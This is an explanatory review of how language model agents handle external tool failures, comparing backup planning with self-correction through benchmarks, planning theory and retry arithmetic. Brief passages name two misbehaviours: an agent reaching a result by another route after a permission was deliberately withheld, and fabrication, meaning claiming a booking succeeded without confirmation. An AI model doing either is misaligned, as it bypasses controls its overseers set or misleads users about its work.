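# How Language Model Agents Recover from External Tool Failures, and Whether Backup Planning Is Separate from Self-Correction

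## What an external tool failure is, and the ways an agent can respond

A language model agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools, which are outside programs that search a database, edit a file or book a seat. The model itself only produces text, so it uses a tool by writing a tool call, a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. Tools sometimes fail, and the agent then has to respond. Since 2023 researchers have studied how well a model finds and fixes its own mistakes, which they call self-correction. More recently, several groups have studied how well an agent finds another way to its goal when a tool fails through no fault of the agent's. This is backup planning, and whether it is a separate ability from self-correction is still an open question.

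### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a tool call, a program called the client runs it and adds the result to the conversation as text, and the model reads the conversation again before writing another call or an answer. The loop is the same when a tool fails. As Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, the failure reaches the model only as text in the conversation history. The agent has to work out what to do next from that history.

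Suppose a user asks for a seat on a morning flight from Lisbon to Vienna on 12 March. The agent has three tools. `book_trip` takes the cities and the date, then picks a flight and reserves a seat in one call. `find_flights` lists flights with their numbers, and `reserve_seat` reserves a seat on a flight by its number. The agent sensibly calls `book_trip` and gets back the text "Service unavailable". The user can still have the flight, because the other two tools together do the same job. But the agent has to recognize this, call them in the right order and pass the flight number from the first to the second.

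### Internal and external errors

The example follows a pattern from *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the first benchmark for such failures. The paper distinguishes internal errors from external ones. Internal errors are caused by the agent's own mistakes, such as passing the wrong arguments to a function, while external errors occur for reasons beyond its control. Sending `book_trip` a date that has already passed is an internal error, whereas a crash of the booking company's server causes an external one.

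*CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) splits the internal class further. An agent can pick a real but unsuitable tool, call a tool that does not exist, omit or add a parameter, or supply a wrong value. The paper separates these from "environment errors", such as timeouts and missing permissions.

An older vocabulary from dependability engineering draws this distinction slightly differently. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) use "failure" for behaviour that deviates from what the caller expects and "fault" for the underlying cause. When one system relies on another, a failure in the second is an external fault for the first. A bug in the booking company's code is therefore an internal fault for the company, and the failure it causes is an external fault for the agent.

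Some cases don't fit clearly in either class. Suppose the booking company renames the parameter `date` to `departure_date`. The agent still sends `date`, and the server rejects it as an unknown argument. The cause is external, but the error message looks just like the one the agent would get for inventing a parameter, and the remedy is also to rewrite the call. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) introduces this fault in an experiment and counts it as a tool failure.

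Huang and colleagues classify a missing permission as an external failure. But the agent may have mistakenly logged in with the wrong account. Or somebody may have withheld the permission on purpose, in which case reaching the same result by another route would be circumventing a rule rather than following a backup plan.

The empty search result is the oddest of the three because the tool worked and returned a true answer. Wang and colleagues still use it to illustrate an external error. In their example, a flight-booking service has no flights that meet the criteria, so the agent must try other carriers. An agent that had misspelt "Vienna" might receive the same empty list, but that error would be internal.

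### Why the message often leaves the cause open

The Model Context Protocol (2025) is a widely used open standard for connecting agents to external tools. Its specification has a single flag, `isError`, for errors that arise while a tool runs. The flag covers failures of the service behind the tool, invalid input and breaches of business rules, so an agent can distinguish a crashed server from a badly formatted date only by the wording of the error.

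Model Context Protocol's *1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors* put bad arguments under that flag so that the model can read the error message and correct its call. Its example is a `book_flight` call with a date in the past. Such mistakes had counted as protocol errors, which the model never sees, according to the developer documentation in Model Context Protocol's *Errors*. The change also puts the agent's own mistakes in the same category as the tool's failures.

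Web status codes, the three-digit numbers that servers return, only partly help an agent work out why a request failed. A 404 means that the server cannot find what the client asked for, but MDN's *404 Not Found*, a page in a standard reference for web developers, notes that the code does not indicate whether the loss is temporary or permanent. The common causes it lists include mistyped addresses, which would be the agent's mistake, and moved or deleted pages, which would not. A 404 can also mean that the server refused the request, since MDN's *403 Forbidden* explains that a server may send 404 instead of 403, the code for a forbidden request, to hide that the item exists.

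More information does not necessarily solve this problem. *Fine-MFA* (2026) tests how well AI agents can trace another agent's failure to its source. The best configuration, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in the Codex software, scored 75.71 on grounding its account in evidence but only 39.26 on locating the source error and 35.56 on classifying it. These results apply only indirectly to an agent in the middle of a booking, because the test measures investigation and involves agents that handle images as well as text. However, an agent in mid-task usually has less of the record to work with.

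### How long a fault lasts and whether it shows

For choosing what to do, two other properties of a fault matter at least as much as its cause.

Tool failures differ in how long they last. A transient fault clears by itself, while a permanent one persists however often the agent repeats the call. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, simulate transient faults with messages such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable" and "Too Many Requests", and permanent ones with messages such as "Tool Permanently Removed" and "Access Forbidden". Iannillo and colleagues add a class of intermittent failures, which come and go in bursts. Real messages are often less informative than these. A plain "Service unavailable" from `book_trip` could mean that the service is overloaded for ten seconds or that the company has shut down. Retrying the call is also a quick test of whether the fault is transient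 or permanent.

The other property is visibility. An explicit failure comes with an error message. In a silent failure (Zhu and colleagues write "implicit", Kraishan "quiet"), the call appears to succeed and the result has the right format, but the content is wrong or incomplete. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a negative stock count caused by a delayed inventory update, which is recognizable as an error because stock can't be negative. Kraishan produces silent failures by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropping an element from a list or replacing a field. In the flight case, `find_flights` might return a list that is missing the only morning flight. This is harder to notice, because there is no error message and a shorter list of flights looks normal.

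Whether a fault is silent or explicit is independent of whether it is transient or permanent, and Zhu and colleagues combine the two properties to get four kinds of fault. For example, a stale price that refreshes after a minute is a silent, transient fault, while a retired tool that returns "gone" on every call is an explicit, permanent one.

### Four responses

An agent that has noticed a failure can fix the call, retry it unchanged, switch to another route, or stop and report. The right response depends on the fault and on what else is available.

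| What went wrong | In the flight example | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made a mistake | `book_trip` rejects a date in the past | Fix the call |
| Transient fault | `book_trip` is overloaded for a few seconds | Retry, if a second call can do no harm |
| Permanent fault, another route open | The company has withdrawn `book_trip`, but the other two tools work | Switch route |
| Permanent fault, no other route | All three tools are down for good | Stop and report |
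| Silent failure | `find_flights` leaves out the morning flight | Notice it first, then retry, switch or stop as above |

The proviso about harm matters because a timeout does not prove that the booking failed. The server may have reserved the seat and then lost the connection, in which case a retry could leave the user with two seats. Woo and colleagues would therefore allow automatic retries only for calls that only read data, calls that have no further effect when repeated, and calls where the tool's own system filters out duplicates. In all other cases, the client should check what happened to the first call. Switching to another route carries the same risk, although it gets less attention. An agent that gives up on a timed-out `book_trip` call and books through `reserve_seat` can also buy a second seat.

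Published schemes rarely include all four responses, which affects how their results should be interpreted. Woo and colleagues prescribe retrying for transient errors, correcting the value for fixable ones, and stopping for unrecoverable ones such as a 403. They hold that no single action is correct for ambiguous errors, such as a missing file. Zhu and colleagues include retrying, switching and stopping. Huang and colleagues want the agent to retry a limited number of times, then either skip the step and do the rest of the task, or finish and tell the user that it needs further guidance. Their scheme does not include switching to an equivalent tool, so a good score on their external errors is not quite a measure of backup planning.

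Woo and colleagues hold that an agent should stop when it gets a 403 error, while Zhu and colleagues, who class 403 as a permanent fault, hold that it should switch to another tool if one can do the job and stop only if none can. Both answers make sense for the tasks in question, and the error text doesn't help the agent choose between them. An agent can fix or retry a call using little more than the call itself and the message that came back, but to switch, it has to return to the goal, review its remaining tools and put together a sequence that reaches the same end. This is the main reason to suspect that backup planning might be a different ability.

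Stopping depends on the same survey of the remaining tools, because an agent is justified in giving up only if it has grounds to think there is no other way to complete the task. The agent's final answer must also be honest. Researchers call it fabrication when an agent states as fact a result it never obtained, such as telling the user "your seat is booked" when no tool confirmed a booking.

### The self-correction methods behind the contrast

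Wang and colleagues contrast their question with earlier work in which models corrected their own mistakes, including two methods from 2023. In one of these, *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model wrote a draft, criticised it and revised it, for up to four rounds and with no extra training. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks. Mathematics scores hardly changed because the model failed to detect errors in its answers; ChatGPT's feedback amounted to "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, mathematics scores rose by more than 5 points.

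*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for agents that act over many steps. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model writes a short lesson about what went wrong. The lesson goes into a memory that usually holds one to three lessons, the environment resets, and the actor tries again with access to them. On AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, an agent using this method completed 130 of 134 tasks. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Shinn and colleagues stopped the runs after four trials because the agent was not improving. They concluded that the method cannot solve tasks that need a lot of diversity and exploration.

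That conclusion may be relevant to tool failures, since an agent whose approach is blocked needs to explore others, but no tool had broken in WebShop. Reflexion also allows a change of approach, as Shinn and colleagues mention that a lesson can contain a whole new long-term plan. Two other limits are clearer. Kraishan observes that both methods assume the problem has already been identified, which fits the result in mathematics. Reflexion also resets the environment before each new trial, and a live booking service offers no such reset.

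Both ideas have since become common. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies Self-Refine as a technique that improves answers by using more computation when the model is run. Woo and colleagues report that Google's agent framework has a Reflect-and-Retry plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times, with guidance to reflect. If `book_trip` is permanently unavailable, the agent will fail three more times unless reflection leads it to another tool.

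### What "separate" could mean

Backup planning and self-correction can be called separate capabilities based on how models score on them, without claiming that they use separate machinery inside the model. If they were one ability, models that are good at one would be good at the other, and whatever improved one would also improve the other. This pattern can fail in three ways, each of which gives a test of whether the capabilities are separate.

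Models might rank differently on fixing failed calls and finding new routes. One model might beat another at fixing its calls but lose to it at switching routes. Such a reversal would be better evidence that the abilities are separate than every model doing worse at switching, since switching may simply be harder. Extra difficulty alone would lower both models' scores but would not normally change their order. Finding reversals requires scoring the same models on both abilities, with enough runs that the reversals are not due to chance.

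Backup planning might also improve with model size or training while self-correction does not, or the reverse. Zhu and colleagues find that recovery from tool faults grows more slowly with model size than ordinary task success does. This is relevant, but it doesn't compare recovery with self-correction. Shinn and colleagues found that a small model, starchat-beta, solved 26% of a set of coding problems both with and without Reflexion, a self-correction method, and they concluded that self-correction emerges only in stronger models. Since self-correction also depends on scale, a proper comparison would measure both abilities across one family of models.

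Finally, an aid might help an agent fix a failed call or find another route, but not both. An error message that names the bad argument should make the call easier to fix, but it doesn't identify other routes. A list of equivalent tools should do the reverse. If each aid raised only the score it was meant to raise, that would be good evidence of two separate abilities, provided the other score also had room to rise.

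An agent must notice a failure before it can either fix the call or find another route, which complicates all three tests. A model that misses failures will do badly at both, so the two scores will be correlated across models even if the later steps have little in common. It therefore helps to measure noticing separately, as Kraishan does.

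## Theory: repairing a step and finding another route

### A task as a graph of tool calls

Researchers often describe an agent's tools as a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. In *GOAT* (2025), a method for training tool-using agents, each node is a tool, and an arrow runs from one tool to another if the output of the first can fill an argument of the second. In the flight example, an arrow runs from `find_flights` to `reserve_seat` because `find_flights` returns the flight number that `reserve_seat` needs. If we add a start node for what the user has supplied and a goal node for the reserved seat, one path from start to goal goes through `book_trip` alone, and the other goes through `find_flights` and then `reserve_seat`.

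When an agent self-corrects, it keeps the same path through its tools and changes the inputs, such as the date it gives to `book_trip`. In backup planning, it excludes a tool, such as a withdrawn `book_trip`, and looks for a path through the remaining tools.

An agent has to diagnose its own output to fix a call. Finding a new path requires the agent to know which outputs fit which inputs and then search. It needs to know that the tool won't work, but not why it failed.

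Bholani (2026), in *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents*, describes a program that finds new paths without a language model. Every arrow has a weight, and Dijkstra's algorithm finds the path with the lowest total weight. When a tool fails, the program sets the weights of that tool's arrows to infinity and runs the algorithm again from the current point. In one example, a refund normally goes through the customer records, the payment company Stripe and an email, with a total weight of 4. If Stripe and email both fail, the best remaining path uses another payment company, Razorpay, and a text message, with a total weight of 6. The program calls a language model only when no path is left, to choose a lesser goal or escalate. It handled all 19 test scenarios correctly with 9 calls to the language model, while an agent that used the model to reason about every step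 needed 123.

The program had a considerable advantage because the graph it received already contained the backup paths. A language model agent usually gets a list of tool descriptions and has to infer the arrows. This is hard even offline. *GOAT* found that having a language model test every pairing of outputs and inputs took too much computation, so it first removed the obvious mismatches with filters that needed little. Searching a small graph takes a computer less than a millisecond, so an agent's main difficulty is probably knowing the graph.

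A path is also too simple a model for a tool that needs several inputs at once. If `reserve_seat` required both a passport number and a flight number, losing the source of either would block the call. *HyperAgent* (2026) represents each tool as a hyperedge, a link that can join any number of inputs to any number of outputs. Finding a backup then means finding a set of compatible sources.

The graph classifies remedies, which don't always match the causes of failures. The renamed parameter was an external error, but the agent only had to rewrite the call. An agent that picks an unsuitable tool makes an internal error, but has to replace the node to fix it. To measure backup planning, researchers therefore have to control both which remedy works and whether the error is internal or external.

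### What planning research proved

Classical planning is the branch of AI in which a program computes a sequence of actions from an exact description of the starting state, the available actions and the goal. Its researchers studied broken plans long before language models existed, but they used "repair" in another sense. Plan repair meant adapting the old plan, often trying to keep as much of it as possible, while replanning meant computing a new plan from the current state. If an agent replaces `book_trip` with the other two tools and leaves the user's hotel booking alone, a planning researcher could call that repair, although it is backup planning as defined here.

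The failures in this literature also tend to be external. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), for instance, attributes them to outside events and the actions of other agents. Studies that compare repair with replanning are therefore mostly comparing two ways of doing backup planning, and their results are only indirectly relevant to self-correction.

In *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, Nebel and Koehler (1995) asked whether modifying an old plan is easier than making a new one. They compared the question of whether any plan solves the new problem with the question of whether some plan solves it while keeping at least k steps of the old one. The second question can't be easier in general, because the two are the same when k is zero. Both are PSPACE-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size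 of the problem.

Keeping old steps can even make the problem harder. Nebel and Koehler proved that in some cases planning from scratch takes polynomial time but conservative modification is NP-complete, meaning no fast general method for it is known. This is true even when the old and new goals differ in only one condition. A planner that can reuse or discard any part of the old plan avoids this extra difficulty, but it is still not guaranteed to save time on hard problems.

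They concluded that keeping as many steps as possible makes sense only if there is a penalty for dropping steps already planned. They also wrote that "plan generation and plan modification cannot be separated", because finding the largest reusable part of a plan is itself PSPACE-hard. Their result is about algorithms, but it is still a reason not to assume that backup planning and self-correction are separate abilities just because they have different names.

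These are worst-case results, and repair can do better in practice. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, compared a repair method with replanning from scratch and found that repair kept more of the original plan and could produce new plans more efficiently. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, quotes figures from one set of the 2006 runs: repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions, and replanning changed 66.0%. Fox and colleagues measured the efficiency gain on particular problems, so it is consistent with Nebel and Koehler's proof that repair can't be guaranteed to be more efficient on every problem.

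Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, ran a similar comparison on 500 travel itineraries that had lost a flight, a hotel or an attraction. For full replanning, a language model extracted the user's requirements and a constraint solver built a new itinerary. For repair, a program with no language model replaced the broken part and widened the repair only if that failed. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, replanning succeeded in 97.0% of cases and repair in 96.8%, a difference of one case. But replanning made 6.6 changes on average when it succeeded, and repair made one. Replanning with Gemini did best when several things failed at once. The rate of valid itineraries alone would not show most of the difference between these methods.

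A failure spreads further when more of the plan's steps depend on one another. Tewari shows that if one step breaks at random, the agent has to recheck 1 + R/n steps on average, where n is the number of steps and R is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or indirectly. The average is three steps for a chain of five, where R is 10, and one step if all five are independent. This is a worst case, because a substitute with the same effect leaves the later steps intact. If `reserve_seat` secures the same flight that `book_trip` would have chosen, the airport taxi doesn't have to change, but if the only seat left is on an evening flight, the taxi and perhaps the hotel do. An experiment with a drop-in substitute is therefore an easier test of backup planning than one in which the new route changes the rest of the task.

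An agent can also prepare for failure before it starts. *Fault Tolerant Planning* (Domshlak, 2013) studies plans that reach the goal in every run with at most κ faults. In its example, a robot starts without a spare tyre and has to cross roads where it may get a flat. The robot drives straight to its destination if the plan allows for no faults, picks up a spare on the way if it allows for one, and collects both available spares before entering the risky roads if it allows for two.

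Such plans branch wherever a fault may occur. Planning for every possible outcome is EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. But Domshlak proved that if each action has a single intended effect, planning for at most κ faults stays in PSPACE, which makes it no harder in the worst case than ordinary planning for a simple sequence of actions. If the number of possible effects per action is also bounded, a program can efficiently translate the task into an ordinary planning problem. In tests on grids with randomly placed spare tyres, this translation settled more tasks within ten minutes than a planner designed for uncertain outcomes did.

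A limit on the number of faults doesn't specify how long a fault lasts. If `book_trip` fails once and κ is 1, the plan can call it again, because the model allows no further fault. To represent a withdrawn tool, the planner has to treat the fault as a lasting change in the world, like the robot's flat tyre, and the plan then needs a substitute for the tool.

### Retrying or switching, in numbers

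An agent that receives "Service unavailable" rarely knows whether the fault will last. If the fault is transient with probability 0.5, and a retry clears a transient fault half the time, the first retry succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

If that retry fails, a permanent fault becomes more likely. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, each failed retry halves the odds that the fault is transient, from 1:1 to 1:2, then 1:4, then 1:8. The probability of a transient fault therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9. Since a retry succeeds half the time when the fault is transient, the chance that the next retry works falls from 0.25 to 0.17, then 0.10, then 0.06.

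Suppose the agent also has a backup that uses one call, as a retry does, and works with probability 0.15. The second retry is more likely to work than the backup (0.17 against 0.15), but the third is less likely to (0.10), so the agent should try the backup after two failed retries. With three calls available, this gives a 0.47 chance of success, compared with 0.44 for three retries. The gain is small because the backup is unlikely to work. A backup with a chance above 0.25 should come before any retry, and the two working tools in the flight example would probably be above that threshold.

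The answer also depends heavily on the prior, the probability of a transient fault before any retry.

| Prior for a transient fault | 1st retry | 2nd retry | 3rd retry | 4th retry | Retries before trying a 0.15 backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 |

Below a prior of 0.30, even the first retry is a worse choice than this weak backup, so the agent should switch immediately. A fixed rule of three retries therefore allows too many in some settings and too few in others, depending on how common permanent faults are.

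Tewari proves that diagnosing a failure has no value if every possible finding would lead to the same action. With the even prior and the 0.15 backup, a free and perfect diagnosis would raise the chance of success on the next call from 0.25 to 0.325, because the agent would retry only transient faults and use the backup for the rest. But if the backup works with probability 0.6, the agent can switch to it without any diagnosis, because a retry would succeed only half the time even if the fault were transient. An agent can't fix its own mistake without a diagnosis, because it has to find the mistake first.

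In practice, a retry and a backup seldom take the same number of calls or carry the same risk. The backup in the flight example takes two calls, so its 0.15 chance of success is only 0.075 per call, and the agent should make a third retry before switching. The risk of a duplicate booking after a timeout matters more. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, test how agents handle such risks, and *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a program that looks for the intended result before any retry. For a booking, that check adds one call, which is minor compared with paying for a second ticket.

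The calculation also assumes that the backup fails independently. If `book_trip` and `reserve_seat` run on the same server, each failed retry makes it more likely that both are down. The agent can also take the other route temporarily. Bholani proposes, but does not test, a "circuit breaker" that stops sending requests to a failed tool and later sends one trial request to see whether it has recovered.

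Actual models may not follow anything like this calculation. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the agent could retry safely by reusing a code that lets the server recognize a repeated request. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid code in 39 of 40 decisions when a spare code was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the spare was labeled "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra reused the valid code every time.

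### Whether two computations mean two capabilities

A trained model may handle self-correction and backup planning with one general skill, even though the first depends on diagnosis and the second on alternatives and search. Both tasks require the model to read tool descriptions, keep track of the goal and predict what a call will do, so a model that does these things well might be good at both. The differences between the tasks therefore don't show that the capabilities are separate, even if an engineer would write a separate program for each.

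Planning research has examples of such sharing. Fast Downward, the ordinary planner Domshlak used, found fault-tolerant plans with the same kind of search it uses for simple ones. Pineda, Lu and colleagues, in *Fault-Tolerant Planning under Uncertainty*, define a fault broadly enough to cover both a wrongly selected action and an abnormal condition, and they plan for a bounded number of either kind. A planner may therefore not need to distinguish its own errors from external failures.

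*Plan-and-Patch* (2026) comes closer to language model agents. It trains one model both to write plans and to repair them. After a failure, a separate component called the executor marks the part of the plan that needs repair and supplies feedback, and the model rewrites only that part. One network can evidently learn both jobs. However, the executor does much of the diagnosis, which should be what distinguishes self-correction from backup planning, and this weakens the evidence that the two are a single skill.

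There is also evidence that trained models can judge a tool correctly and still not act on the judgment. In an experiment in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents had a search tool that kept failing and a backup that never failed. When the researchers elicited the models' judgments of the failing tool's results, Qwen2.5-7B called them useless 97% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 81% of the time, yet neither abandoned the tool. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B called the results useless about as often (86% and 76%) but did switch to the backup.

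Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, then, failed to act on their judgments. This is consistent with the idea that switching takes more than diagnosis. It is almost as consistent with Qwen3 models being better agents overall, and the experiment did not test whether the same models could fix their own mistakes.

The graph model is a good reason to look for two capabilities, but only measurements on trained models can establish that they exist. The graph model suggests testing this by adding tools to an agent's list, which makes the search for another route larger but leaves a wrong date in a call as easy to correct as before. If the two capabilities are separate, a longer list should hurt rerouting much more than fixing calls. Researchers would have to run both tasks with the same lists, because a longer list also means more text to read, which alone could lower both scores.

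## Experiments that block one route and leave another open

The most direct test of backup planning is to break a tool that an agent needs while leaving a second route to the same goal. In the flight example, an experimenter would disable `book_trip` as soon as the agent called it, then check whether the agent still reserved a seat through `find_flights` and `reserve_seat`. The experimenter would also run the same tasks with every tool working, and the difference between the two scores would measure how much the fault hurt performance. That difference doesn't explain why the agent failed, so the results of *Hell or High Water*, the best-known experiment of this kind, are easy to misread.

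### Two routes to every answer

Wang and colleagues, who published the benchmark in August 2025, built its tools from Spider, a public collection of questions about databases. Each question comes with a query in SQL, the standard database language, that produces the answer. The researchers kept only questions whose query contains a smaller query. For example, one question asks for the employee numbers and salaries of everybody who reports to Shelley. Its query first looks up Shelley's employee number, then finds the people whose manager has that number.

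A program turned each query into three Python functions, replacing specific values such as "Shelley" with arguments:

- `function_987` takes a manager's first name and returns the numbers and salaries of the people who report to that manager.
- `function_985` takes a first name and returns that person's employee number.
- `function_986` takes managers' employee numbers and returns the numbers and salaries of the people who report to them.

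Calling `function_987` therefore gives the same answer as calling `function_985` and passing the result to `function_986`. As with `book_trip`, two functions together can replace one, and the two routes have no function in common.

The full collection has 4,450 functions. The function and argument names are uninformative (the argument of `function_987` is called `lambda_epsilon`), so an agent has to read the documentation and can't rely on similar code it saw in training. To find functions, the agent calls `search_tools`, which returns up to nine names with short descriptions, and then `get_info`, which returns the full documentation for one of them.

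Filtering left only 413 questions. The researchers expanded these to 922 by swapping in other values from the same database, such as another manager's name. They used 92 to develop the prompts and 830 for the test. Many test questions are therefore close variants of one another, so the test set is less informative than 830 independent questions would be.

For each question, the program knows which functions belong to a working route. The first time the agent calls one of them, the program replaces it with a version that always fails and returns a message such as "function_987 is currently unavailable. Please try a different function." Because the program disables whichever of these functions the agent tries first, the agent can't avoid the failure by happening to start on the open route. If it had started with `function_985`, the program would have disabled that and left `function_987` working.

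Wang and colleagues print one successful run by Qwen 2.5 72B in full. After `function_987` failed, the agent chose `function_986`, which needed Shelley's employee number. The agent searched for "employee manager id" and got nine results, none of which was the function it needed. It added "first name" to the search and found `function_985`, which returned the number, 205. Passing 205 to `function_986` produced the answer, an employee with the number 206 and a salary of 8,300. Both searches also returned the disabled function, and after the first, the agent considered it again before rejecting it. Even this small backup plan required the agent to work backwards from a missing input and reword a failed search.

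### Accuracy with and without the fault

All five models lost more than a third of their accuracy. They date from 2024, so the figures apply to that generation. Wang and colleagues left out the latest commercial models because of cost, and ran only preliminary tests on models trained to reason at length before answering.

| Model | No fault | With fault | Share of accuracy lost | No-fault accuracy squared |
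|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 42.4% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 36.5% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 39.2% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 44.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 44.9% | 41.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents cannot reliably use feedback from their environment to find backup plans, which they find surprising because the error message is so explicit. But an agent with no particular weakness at switching would also lose a lot of accuracy, because it has to solve the problem again after the fault. The last column, which is not from the paper, is a rough estimate of that effect. It is the square of the agent's no-fault accuracy, which assumes that the agent must succeed twice, independently, with the same chance each time as without a fault.

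GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 came within about two points of this estimate, which is within the margin of error. Llama 3.1 beat it by 5 points, Qwen fell short by 6, and Gemini fell short by 10. Because so many of the questions are variants, only Gemini's gap is clearly more than noise. For most of these models, then, the drop is about what one would expect from having to succeed twice, so it isn't good evidence of a separate difficulty with switching.

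The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Success on the two routes is probably correlated, since a clearly worded question is easier to answer by either one. The agent also triggers the fault by calling a correct function, whether or not it would have finished the task. Both factors would raise the expected accuracy, so a model could match the estimate and still be bad at switching routes.

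An agent in the no-fault runs could use either route, but after the fault it had only one. If Gemini found each route independently and with equal probability, its 71.4% would imply a 47% chance of finding each one and only a 22% chance of finding both. Its actual 41.1% is far above 22%. A cleaner baseline would come from deleting one route before the run began, with no error message. This would measure how hard the remaining route is for an agent that never lost the other one.

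The losses in the table are some evidence for a separate ability. If models only had to succeed twice, stronger models would lose a smaller share of their accuracy, with Gemini losing 29% and Llama 3.1 losing 58%. In fact, all five models lost between 36.5% and 44.9%, and Gemini lost only slightly less than Llama 3.1. Being better at the ordinary task seems to have given little protection against the fault. Five models are too few to be sure, and the experiment had no matching test of how well the same models fix their own mistakes.

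### Whether the agents saw the other route

The abstract of the paper describes agents that can often identify the right function but then fail to pursue an alternative when it breaks. This suggests an agent that sees another option and doesn't take it. The paper's own breakdown of failed runs mostly points elsewhere. In 53 to 66% of failures, depending on the model, the correct function never appeared in the agent's search results. In 12 to 26% it appeared but the agent never used it. Failures to combine functions in the right order made up 7 to 14%, and failures to call the right function properly another 6 to 14%. (The failure totals for Llama 3.1 and Qwen don't match their accuracy figures, so these ranges are more reliable than the figures for any one model.)

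A failed search can still be a failure of backup planning, because the agent has to work out what to search for. But the category includes both agents that searched badly and agents that stopped searching, and only those that stopped would be ignoring the advice to try something else.

The breakdown also mixes failures that the fault caused with failures that would have happened anyway. Gemini failed 28.6% of questions without a fault and 58.9% with one. If it failed all of the first group again when there was a fault, those questions made up about half of its failures with a fault. For Llama 3.1, the same calculation gives three quarters.

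The share of calling errors is small partly because about 86% of the benchmark's functions take one argument or none, which leaves little to get wrong in a call. The benchmark is therefore a much harder test of finding functions than of self-correction.

Wang and colleagues also ran a version without search, in which the prompt listed 3, 9, 27 or 81 functions. With three, the list contained only the functions that made up the two routes, and the fault reduced Qwen's accuracy only slightly. With 81, Qwen's accuracy under the same fault fell below 40%, close to its result when it had to search. So Qwen could usually switch routes when the list contained no unrelated functions, and much of its difficulty came from finding the other route in a longer list.

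Gemini's failures in this version fit the graph model's prediction that a longer list of functions should interfere more with finding a route than with fixing a call. Its failures rose from 211 with three functions to 510 with 81. Multiplying these totals by the reported shares shows that cases in which it never used the right function rose from about 69 to 280, while those in which it tried the right function but couldn't get it to work rose only from about 108 to 151.

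This is suggestive, but the comparison isn't fair. An agent that never picks the right function can't misuse it, so a longer list of functions hides some calling errors. A longer list also makes the right function harder to pick, whether or not anything has broken.

### Model size, longer backups and clearer questions

Larger models were generally more accurate, but they were no more resilient to the fault. Wang and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 and four of Qwen 2.5, and the fault lowered accuracy at every size. Only one model, a mid-sized Qwen, did worse than a smaller one, because it tended to ignore formatting instructions. The experiment did not measure self-correction in the same models, so it can't show whether self-correction and resilience scale differently.

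Backup plans with several calls were no harder than those with one. Gemini answered 43.2% of questions correctly when the backup plan needed several calls and 38.3% when it needed one, while GPT-4o scored 37.3% and 39.9%. The Llama models did better when the plan needed several calls, and Llama 3.1 did much better (40.0% against 14.5%).

The way the groups formed helps explain this odd result. The agent's own first choice determined which route remained. An agent that started on the longer route had probably failed to find the direct function, which then became its backup. The comparison therefore doesn't show that agents recover just as well when the backup is longer, and even the longer backups here took at most three steps.

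Some of the original questions were ambiguous, for example about whether they meant national or regional elections, so the researchers reran two models with clarifying hints. Qwen improved to 71.1% without the fault and 47.7% with it. The hints removed much of Qwen's shortfall against the succeed-twice estimate, which is 50.6% with hints (71.1% squared), so ambiguity may have caused a good part of that shortfall. Llama 3.3 got worse with hints, scoring 54.2% without the fault and 36.5% with it. The fault still reduced both models' accuracy by about a third.

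Bad questions can't explain all of the failures, because different models failed on different questions. Agreement among the five models was 0.246, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The prompt may have made switching less likely. In its worked examples, the agent corrects its own errors, but no function becomes unavailable and the agent never switches to another tool. In one example, the agent asks for a field that isn't in the output, then prints the output and finds the right field. In another, it passes a whole number to a function that requires a decimal, reads the error and converts the number. The version of the prompt with search also shows an agent rewording a search that returned nothing useful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the models are sensitive to the prompt, but they did not test examples that show a switch.

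### When no route is left

The researchers also tested whether agents stop when they cannot solve a problem. They limited the agent to functions that could not solve the problem and counted how many turns it took before stopping. Llama 3.3 was much more likely to stop before its turns ran out, while Qwen 2.5 usually carried on. On solvable questions, runs that ended in a correct answer were shorter than runs that ended in a wrong one.

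The paper doesn't make it entirely clear what the agents faced in this test. Its introduction describes correct functions that are present but return an error, while its analysis section describes a set containing only irrelevant functions. In the first case, the agent would have explicit evidence of an outage. In the second, it would have to infer from repeated poor search results that the right function didn't exist.

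The standard prompt also offered the agent only two actions, running more code or stopping once it had found a correct solution. Unless the researchers changed the prompt for this test, it didn't provide for giving up, so Qwen may have persisted partly because it was following instructions. The test measured the number of turns, which doesn't show whether an agent that stopped told the user the real reason.

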